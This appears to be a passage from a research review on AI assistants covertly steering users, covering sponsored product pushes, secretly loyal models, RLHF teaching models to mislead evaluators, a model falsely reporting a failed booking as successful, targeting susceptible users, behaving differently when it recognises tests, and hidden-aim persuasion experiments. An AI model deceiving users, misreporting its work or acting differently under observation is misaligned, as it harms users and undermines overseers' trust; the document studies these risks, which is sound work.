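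In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81–94% of trials, depending on the conditions. When models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a user who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong and usually wouldn't have learned why the assistant had mentioned the alternative.

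Some models also promoted products that were likely to harm the user. When a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, the prompt encouraged models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans, while the other nine models tested did so more than 60% of the time.

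These experiments had no real customers, so they measure what models recommend, not what people buy. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The models tested differed widely, which shows that favouring the sponsor is not inevitable, and many favoured the user more when told to. But even when told to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight at rates that were often above 90%.

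Users may be able to protect themselves in some cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The request did not solve the problem of harmful products. Users also have to know to make the request, and someone who trusts the assistant has little reason to make it.

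### Loyalties built in during training

A developer's staff could hide an aim more thoroughly by training it into the model than by writing it in the system prompt, which an investigator could obtain and read. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) warns that people who control AI development could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Such an assistant might give excellent advice on almost everything and slant it only when those people's interests were at stake. It might also pass the loyalty on to later models if developers used it to help build them.

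The beneficiary could be one executive, a small group or a government. Somebody with access to training would have to plant the loyalty without colleagues noticing, and the developer's tests would have to miss it. Davidson and colleagues describe a danger that nobody has yet found in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but Anthropic is judging its own models, and a secretly loyal insider would have good reason to encourage a low rating.

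### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their replies. They typically train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. This benefits both developers and users when the advice people approve of is good, but it goes wrong when the advice only seems good.

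An assistant can come to steer its users without any intention to exploit them. Its replies vary by chance, so some sound surer, agree more with the user or give longer explanations. If raters prefer these replies, training makes them more common. The assistant can therefore acquire the cues that earn trust even if nobody knows what they are. A shop also selects for influence, even without training, if it compares two versions of its assistant and keeps the one whose recommendations customers follow more often.

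Two studies from 2024 showed how this could work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Paid evaluators then judged whether the models' answers were right. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. Training made the evaluators approve of more answers, but it barely improved the answers themselves:

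| Task and source of training ratings | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The researchers had chosen the automatic tests to imitate how evaluators checked programs, so training taught the model what evaluators were likely to check.

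Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance. A method that can detect an aim deliberately trained into a model may therefore miss misleading behaviour that nobody intended.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from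 the training data, the lying stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In another setting, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and talked to the assistant about it as they would to a therapist. Only 2% of them were susceptible, meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before.

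An invented example shows why training would favour such a narrow strategy. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of harmful encouragement 20% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. An assistant that is always honest gets 79.0% approval, one that always encourages harm gets 21.4%, and one that encourages harm only in susceptible users and is honest with everyone else gets 80.2%. Training that rewards only approval will push towards the third strategy, even though it gains just 1.2 points over honesty.

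Both studies used models that are now old and much weaker than current ones. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of whom reacted unrealistically. Developers now also train assistants partly on written principles, which should reduce the influence of ratings.

More recently, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a preference model of the kind used to train Anthropic's Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment, for example by confirming a dubious belief or deciding what the user should do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting for high scores did not much change how often replies took over the user's judgment.

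This is more reassuring than the 2024 results, because the training signal did not strongly encourage exploitation. But it did not discourage it either, and the prompts were artificial. Ratings from real users were more worrying. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which Claude could have seriously distorted people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. People choose which conversations to rate, so these may not be typical, but a company that trained directly on such ratings could make the problem worse. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred affirming replies suggests the same risk.

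### How often users hand over their judgment

An assistant can steer people more easily if they ask it to decide for them. To find out how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They measured the potential for harm, since a conversation seldom reveals what the user did next. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

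| What could happen | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant distorts the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user hands over moral or personal judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user hands over decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case, a user might ask whether to send a message now but keep control of the decision. In a severe case, the user lets the assistant make many decisions in different parts of life. Moderate and severe cases, in which users handed over significant decisions or actions, together made up about one conversation in 110. If that rate held for 100 million conversations a day across all assistants, about 900,000 of them would be moderate or severe cases.

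About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them and what to write. The assistant often supplied complete messages for them to send, and users seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes people as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, and Claude as going along with it.

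Some users later regretted following Claude's advice. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had acted on the advice against their own values. For example, a user might send a message Claude had drafted and then say the message didn't sound like them. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not tell the assistant.

These figures are rough. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree about what counts as moderate. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether a few people hand over their judgment constantly or many do it occasionally. Claude's users may also differ from other assistants' users.

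The study found no hidden aim behind Claude's replies, so it is evidence that an assistant could exploit its users, but not that Claude did. Someone who asks an assistant to decide for them has agreed to take its advice, but not to serve a sponsor. An operator who wanted to steer people would find many already asking what to do, often about matters where no result will show whether the advice was good.

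### Aims that nobody chose

A misaligned assistant might influence users as a means to another goal. Suppose training has left an assistant with the goal of finishing its projects regardless of the consequences. It would then have a reason to persuade a manager to approve its work, give it more access or ignore a warning. Influence over people is useful for many other goals too, because people can help or obstruct almost any goal.

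An assistant could come to steer users to serve an aim of its own, and perhaps nobody would benefit. For this to happen, training would have to produce the aim, the assistant would have to be able to work out that influencing people serves it, and the developer would have to miss the problem. Such an assistant could be harder to catch than one trained to win approval, because it could wait to steer users until doing so mattered for its aim.

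Most of the evidence comes from tests that developers run themselves and describe in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. Its *Risk Report* from August argues that hidden, severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. In that report, Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models less likely than harm from use inside the company.

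These ratings concern catastrophes, so an assistant that gave millions of people slightly slanted advice about pensions could still get a low rating. Developers do examine some kinds of manipulation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's next models, which has a section on malicious influence campaigns. But that section mainly concerns what people could do with a model, and a model that refuses to help a propagandist might still steer its own users.

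Tests are also weaker evidence when models recognise them. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, which has extra safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the test transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests make it look safer than it is.

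If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the amount of steering testers saw would depend on which tests it recognised. Suppose it steers users in 5% of ordinary conversations. If it recognised a random 43% of tests, testers would still see steering in 2.85% of all tests (0.57 × 5%) and would probably notice. If it recognised every test of manipulation and few others, they would see no steering. The overall recognition rate matters less than the rate on tests designed to catch steering.

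## What happened when AI advisors were given a hidden aim

Wu and colleagues' experiments had no real customers, but other researchers have given an AI advisor an instruction that its users couldn't see and recorded what the users chose. The effects range from about 30 percentage points in a single choice between two funds to about one point after eight weeks of covert political argument.

### A choice between two index funds

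It is often hard to show that slanted advice made anyone worse off, because people want different things from a product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering a choice in which one option was certain to pay less. In each of six periods, participants received 100 units of play money, with 400 units worth £1, and decided how much to put into an index fund. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units on each contribution and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

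The final value of either fund is:

final value = (contribution − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both providers, so only the first two terms matter. For someone who contributes 45 units per period, their product is 39.1 with provider A (43 × 0.91) and 37.8 with provider B (39 × 0.97). Provider A therefore pays more whether the index rises or falls, which economists call strict dominance. For someone who contributes 100 units, provider B dominates (91.2 against 89.2). The ranking changes at about 67 units. Participants set their contribution before they saw the exact fees, so the researchers knew which provider was better for each person regardless of that person's attitude to risk.

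The AI advisor was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave it the participant's contribution, both sets of fees and the name of a randomly chosen provider to promote, but suggested no arguments or tactics. They told some participants only that they were talking to an AI advisor. They told others that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant playing the bank could earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it.

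For comparison, some participants talked to another participant who earned £2.50 if they chose the provider that person was promoting. A smaller group talked to people who said they worked as financial advisors and who earned the same commission. Of the 300 people who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The shares for those who got advice were:

| Advisor | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund |
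|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay advisor | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot with no stated interest raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Assuming nobody moved against its advice, it corrected about 65% of the people who would have chosen wrongly and misled about 46% of those who would have chosen correctly. Good advice was therefore somewhat more effective than bad advice, relative to the number of people each could have swayed.

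Putting the bank's name on the chatbot and disclosing the bank's interest made no clear difference. Lay advisors were less effective than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse one. Professionals came close to the chatbots when promoting the worse fund, but only 200 investors talked to professionals, so that comparison is imprecise. The lay advisors may also have struggled to tell which fund was better, whereas the model identified it 99% of the time when the researchers asked.

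People who usually chose well were also easy to mislead. Among participants who contributed at least 67 units, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. These participants tended to have higher financial literacy, but some may just have picked the fund with the lower management fee, which was the right choice for anyone contributing that much. Someone who gets the right answer from a rule of thumb may not be able to defend it against a fluent objection.

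The chatbots and human advisors used broadly similar arguments, mostly about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the AI advisors' conversations as more persuasive, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the AI advisors' advantage. Ratings from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 led to similar results, which matters because a model might favour its own writing. It is unclear from either set of ratings what made the conversations persuasive.

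The main weakness of the experiment is that participants had little to lose. If the index grew at its average rate, someone who contributed all 100 units lost only about 6p by choosing the wrong provider. Most participants sent the advisor just one message. People choosing a real pension have a much stronger reason to check the advice, though real funds are harder to compare than two pairs of fees.

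### Hidden aims with and without psychological tactics

Greubel and colleagues let the model decide how to promote a fund. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether giving a model a list of psychological tactics makes it better at pursuing a hidden aim. Their 233 participants considered imaginary decisions that were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included nonexistent products and products that exceeded the buyer's needs. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

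Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated the options again. One agent tried to help the user, another had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third had a similar instruction along with tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency. The table shows how often people's preferred option changed:

| Decision | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
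|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

In the abstract, the rate of harmful switches after financial advice from the neutral agent is higher, at 35.8%. That would make the effect of the hidden aim about 27 points instead of 33. With either figure, many people switched to a harmful option after talking to an agent that was trying to help, so manipulation did not cause every harmful switch in the other groups.

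Researchers often report results like these as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the financial decisions, the odds of a harmful switch were 1.59 with the hidden aim (61.4 / 38.6) and 0.39 with the neutral agent (28.3 / 71.7), so the odds ratio is about 4. But people were only about 2.2 times as likely to make a harmful switch with the hidden aim as with the neutral agent (61.4 / 28.3). The odds ratio for the emotional decisions is higher, about 5, even though the difference in percentage points is smaller, because few people made harmful switches with the neutral agent.

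Giving the agent a list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. One likely reason is that the agent without the list could still flatter, reassure or hurry people if it worked out that this would help. In the emotional decisions, the agent with the list mostly chose gentle tactics, with about 46% of its replies trying to make the user feel good and only 5% using guilt. A chatbot discussing someone's personal problems is likely to be warm and reassuring anyway, so the list may have added little.

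Tactics can also make people suspicious of an advisor. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but some raised the possibility themselves. In the financial decisions, 13% of those whose agent had only a hidden aim did so, compared with 29% of those whose agent also had a list of tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 8% and 10%. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful, including 86% of those who discussed emotional decisions with the agent that had only a hidden aim.

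The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from tactics. It divided 233 people among six groups, leaving fewer than 40 in each. People's ratings of the promoted option suggest tactics helped in financial decisions and hurt in emotional ones, but groups this small could easily produce such a pattern by chance. The researchers also decided which emotional response was best, and someone who thinks venting to a friend can help might not agree that everyone who chose it was worse off.

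### How often a model manipulates and how much people change

If tactics add little, counting them may be a poor way to measure the danger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined this for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

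Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, chose between two invented food supplements, or considered a public policy such as farm subsidy reform in India. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after getting more information. Some talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one side. Others read cards that also favoured one side. At the end, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

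The researchers used two versions of the covert instruction. In one, they told Gemini to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue under the first version and 8.8% under the second. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one under the first version and 37% under the second. Cues probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true shares may be lower.

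Although the first version produced more than three times as many cues, it often changed people no more than the second:

| Subject | Where talking to Gemini beat reading the cards | What the instruction to manipulate added |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Beliefs and willingness to stake a bonus | More people became surer of a view they already leaned towards |
| Public policy | Beliefs and willingness to sign a petition | No clear difference |
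| Health | People changing sides, but only when Gemini had instructions to manipulate | More people changed sides |

In the health task, people who talked to the version of Gemini that wasn't told to manipulate them were less likely to become surer of their view than people who read the cards. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it more cautious. The health cards also included supposed focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards.

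Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. In policy conversations where Gemini made them, people were less likely to move towards its position. They were more likely to move towards it when Gemini disparaged other people or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

A developer that tests a model only by counting manipulative replies could therefore miss much of its influence, because a model can change people's choices by promoting one side politely and accurately, with no guilt or false urgency. But not all such influence is manipulation, since this study's measures of belief and behaviour also count people who heard a good argument and reasonably changed their mind. The fund and supplement choices had no right answer, so this study, unlike Greubel and colleagues' experiment, can't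 show whether people made worse choices.

The results are also harder to interpret because the comparison was with one-sided cards. They show what a conversation adds to slanted written information, but not how it affects someone who would otherwise have read balanced information. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views, even though fewer of them had become surer of those views. A company that tested its assistant only on Americans might seriously misjudge its effect elsewhere.

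### Advice that encourages cheating

An advisor may need less skill when its aim matches what the user is already tempted to do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die and report the result, which nobody could check. Each pip they reported was worth 50p, so a six was worth £3, and the researchers paid one participant in ten. Honest reports would average about 3.5.

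Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to report a higher number. Some texts came from people who stood to earn £3 if a reader followed their advice, though the texts didn't mention this. Others came from GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 that the researchers had trained on the human texts. A comparison group read no advice.

People who read no advice reported an average die roll of 3.98. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so some of these people were already cheating. Dishonest advice from GPT-J raised the average to 4.59, more than doubling the gap. It also raised the share of reported sixes from 21% to 32%, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, with an average report of 4.00.

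Advice written by people had nearly the same effects as GPT-J's. Telling readers whether the author was a person or an AI made no difference, and readers who weren't told could identify the author no better than by guessing. Readers may have used the advice mainly as an excuse. Readers of dishonest advice thought it more justifiable to report a higher number than they had rolled, rating it 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among readers of honest advice. But they didn't pass most of the blame to the advisor.

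In this experiment, the advice benefited the reader but harmed someone else. An assistant could similarly encourage an employee to inflate an expenses claim or a taxpayer to leave out income, and the user might welcome the suggestion. Safeguards that check only for harm to the user would miss such advice.

GPT-J is far weaker than current models, which would often refuse to encourage cheating. The researchers also used only 20 texts of each kind from each source, after discarding incoherent or unclear ones. Participants couldn't ask questions or raise objections. A current model willing to give such advice could answer their doubts, so its effect might be larger.

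### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments measured people's choices soon after a short exchange. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an assistant could persuade people gradually during ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

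The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of a simple comparison between two of them would be about 0.04, so the covert effect could be zero. It is unlikely to exceed about 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

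The covert chatbot could argue only when its user brought up the policy, so the result reflects how often that happened as well as how persuasive the arguments were. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Most people have little reason to discuss a particular economic policy with an assistant, and those who do may already have firm opinions.

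This limit matters much less for commercial advice. Someone who asks which fund to buy has already raised the subject a sponsor cares about. A shop's AI assistant may need to influence only one purchase, not a lasting belief. So although the eight-week result is good evidence that chatbots don't slowly change people's politics, it is weak evidence that people would resist slanted advice they had asked for.

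Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. If campaigns and intelligence agencies had a tool that worked as well as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass political persuasion. But commercial steering would be much harder to see from outside, because a customer who bought the sponsored product would look like any other customer. Detecting it might require the company's own records of its sales and its instructions to the AI.

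### Stakes, openness and checking

The differences in what participants stood to lose, what they knew and what they could check make the sizes of the effects hard to compare:

| Study | What the user could lose | What the user knew about the aim | Whether the user could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | A few pence | Nothing, or that the bank had an interest in the choice | Yes, by calculating from the fees |
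| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing, because the decisions were imaginary | Nothing | No real result to check |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Part of a small bonus | Nothing | Hardly, because the funds and supplements were invented |
| Leib and colleagues | Nothing, and lying could pay | Not that the human advisors had a stake | Yes, each person knew their own roll |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | No immediate loss | Nothing in the covert group | Yes, during eight weeks of normal life |

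None of these experiments put much of anyone's own money at risk, but persuasion can still work when real money is involved. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. By contrast, the AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment was not instructed to push for any particular sum, and it had no clear effect on donations. However, making a small gift to a well-known charity is very different from choosing where to keep one's savings, and people asked for a donation know what they are being persuaded to do.

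The chatbots also differed in what they hid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's covert chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade people, so it had to wait for the subject to come up. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot openly recommended a fund and hid only its reason. It could argue directly because the user had asked for a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues' sponsored-product experiment used the same kind of concealment. Hiding only the reason is probably more dangerous in practice, because the user starts the conversation and expects the advisor to take a side.

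Being able to check advice only helps people who do it. Participants in Greubel and colleagues' study could have found the better fund with four subtractions and two multiplications, but following the chatbot's recommendation was easier. A fact-checking tool might have helped them. It would not have helped participants in Leib and colleagues' study, who already knew the truth, because the advice influenced what they reported, not what they believed.

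Requiring an assistant to be accurate sometimes makes it less able to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the theory. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it was much less effective at promoting the theory.

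The same rule would probably do less to protect an investor. Few good facts support a false conspiracy theory, but a chatbot promoting provider A can truthfully cite its lower order fee, and one promoting provider B can cite its lower management fee. Either argument could mislead someone without a single false statement. Accuracy rules work best when the case for the promoted option depends on a falsehood, which isn't true of many bad purchases.

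### What instructed models can and can't reveal

In most of these experiments, as in Jones and colleagues' tests of persistently wrong advisors, researchers told the model what to promote. The results therefore measure how susceptible people are to slanted advice, not how often assistants give it. The total harm depends on both:

extra bad choices = share of decisions with slanted advice × effect of that advice

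If an assistant slanted its advice in one fund decision in 100, with the 29.3-point effect that Greubel and colleagues found, about three more people in every 1,000 would choose the worse fund. If a company put the instruction in the system prompt for every customer, the increase would be 293 in every 1,000. The experiments help estimate how much slanted advice changes people's choices, but how often assistants give it depends on what operators ask for, which requests models comply with and what they learned in training.

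Models don't always pursue the hidden aim they are given. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended payday loans. Models are more likely to refuse when the request is obviously harmful. An instruction to promote one of two ordinary index funds looks like normal marketing, and GPT-5 mini followed it even when that fund was the wrong one for the customer.

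Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a covert goal and told it not to deceive, but otherwise left it to choose its methods. It still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its policy replies. This is limited evidence that an operator could get manipulation from a model without asking for it, just by giving it a goal.

None of these experiments tested an aim that a model had acquired in training. A trained aim might have weaker effects than an instruction, because the model might pursue it less consistently. Or it might have stronger effects, if the model had learned which users to influence and when, as Williams and colleagues' models did with simulated users. To find out, researchers could train two assistants that differ only in whether they slightly prefer one product, then compare what people choose after talking to each, without instructing either assistant to promote anything. They would need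 to use harmless products and tell participants about the trained preference afterwards.

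## Whether disclosure and legal duties protect users

The usual remedy for slanted advice is to make advisors reveal what they stand to gain. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure should help if people discount the advice by the right amount. But they may not know how much to discount it, and disclosure may also change how the advisor behaves.

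### Human advisors who disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's thesis of the same name describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as judges or advisors. Judges saw six jars, each worth $10 to $27, for about ten seconds apiece from three feet away, then estimated their value. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

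Judges always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisors also earned more when the judge was accurate, while others earned more when the judge's estimate was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large type under the advice told judges how the advisor earned money. The averages were:

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high estimates, disclosed |
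|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Judge's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of judge's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Judge's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When advisors knew that judges would see the note, they raised their advice by another $4. The gap between the advice and the judge's estimate grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance. Judges made larger errors with disclosure than without it, and they probably earned less, though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

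Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisors exaggerated more after disclosure. Advisors who expect people to discount their advice more can exaggerate more to offset this. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The formula for the judge's error shows how an advisor can cancel the benefit of disclosure by increasing the bias in the advice. In the earlier example, the advice was always 40 too high, the judge gave it a weight of 0.4, and the judge's mean squared error was 416. If disclosure lowered the weight to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the error would fall to 349. If the advisor also raised the bias to 60, the error would rise to 529.

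The harm to judges in the coin experiment is hard to interpret because participants tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth than honest advice, which is probably why an undisclosed conflict did judges no measurable harm.

Cain describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Judges kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisors paid for accuracy recommended about $204,500 on average, while those paid for high estimates recommended $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

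Sah later repeated the main experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), which also used house prices. Advisors again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. As in the original, Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed how accurate judges were or how much they discounted the advice. Judges clearly earned less with disclosure only when Sah pooled the two experiments. In other experiments, Sah found that disclosure makes advisors less biased in some contexts. Disclosure therefore seems to make advisors exaggerate in this kind of task, but the harm to judges is less certain, and neither effect is inevitable.

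### Pressure to go along with the advice

When an advisor discloses a conflict of interest, people may also follow the advice because they don't want to disappoint the advisor. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public in Pittsburgh to choose between two dice with different prizes. The better die offered prizes such as a $20 shopping voucher, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred it. Each chooser could see both sets of prizes and got a recommendation from a stranger. Most of the strangers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse die.

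When the advisor had no such conflict, 7% of choosers took the worse die. Later experiments varied the value of the prizes, who disclosed the conflict and whether the advisor could watch. The shares who took the worse die from a conflicted advisor were:

| Experiment | No disclosure | Advisor disclosed | Researchers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice in front of the advisor | 42% | 76% | – |
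| 2. More valuable prizes | 30% | 75% | – |
| 3. Advisor or researchers disclosed | – | 75% | 53% |
| 4. Advisor knew the chooser had been told | – | 77% | 60% |
| 4. Advisor didn't know | – | – | 43% |
| 5. Choice in private | 12% | 42% | – |
| 5. Choice in front of the advisor | 21% | 71% | – |
| 5. Same people, after a private chance to revise | 21% | 41% | – |

In the first two experiments, disclosure made choosers trust the advice less but also made them more uncomfortable rejecting it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain compare this to being asked for money by a beggar. Once the advisor had explained that they would gain if the chooser followed the advice, rejecting it also meant refusing a favour. The pressure was weaker when the researchers disclosed the information, and weakest when choosers knew the advisor was unaware that they had been told.

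Users of an AI assistant usually decide in private, but the effect persisted in the fifth experiment even when decisions were private. Many users would feel no need to do a chatbot a favour, but an assistant could make them feel responsible for someone else, for example by explaining that sponsored purchases keep the service free or help a small shop survive. None of the dice experiments had an AI advisor, so they can't show how well such an appeal would work.

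*Insinuation Anxiety* cites research in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust the advisor more. For example, a patient whose doctor mentions a research grant from a drug company may see the doctor as more honest or more expert.

### Labels on sponsored recommendations

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the kind of label people know from online shopping. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive the one they chose. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

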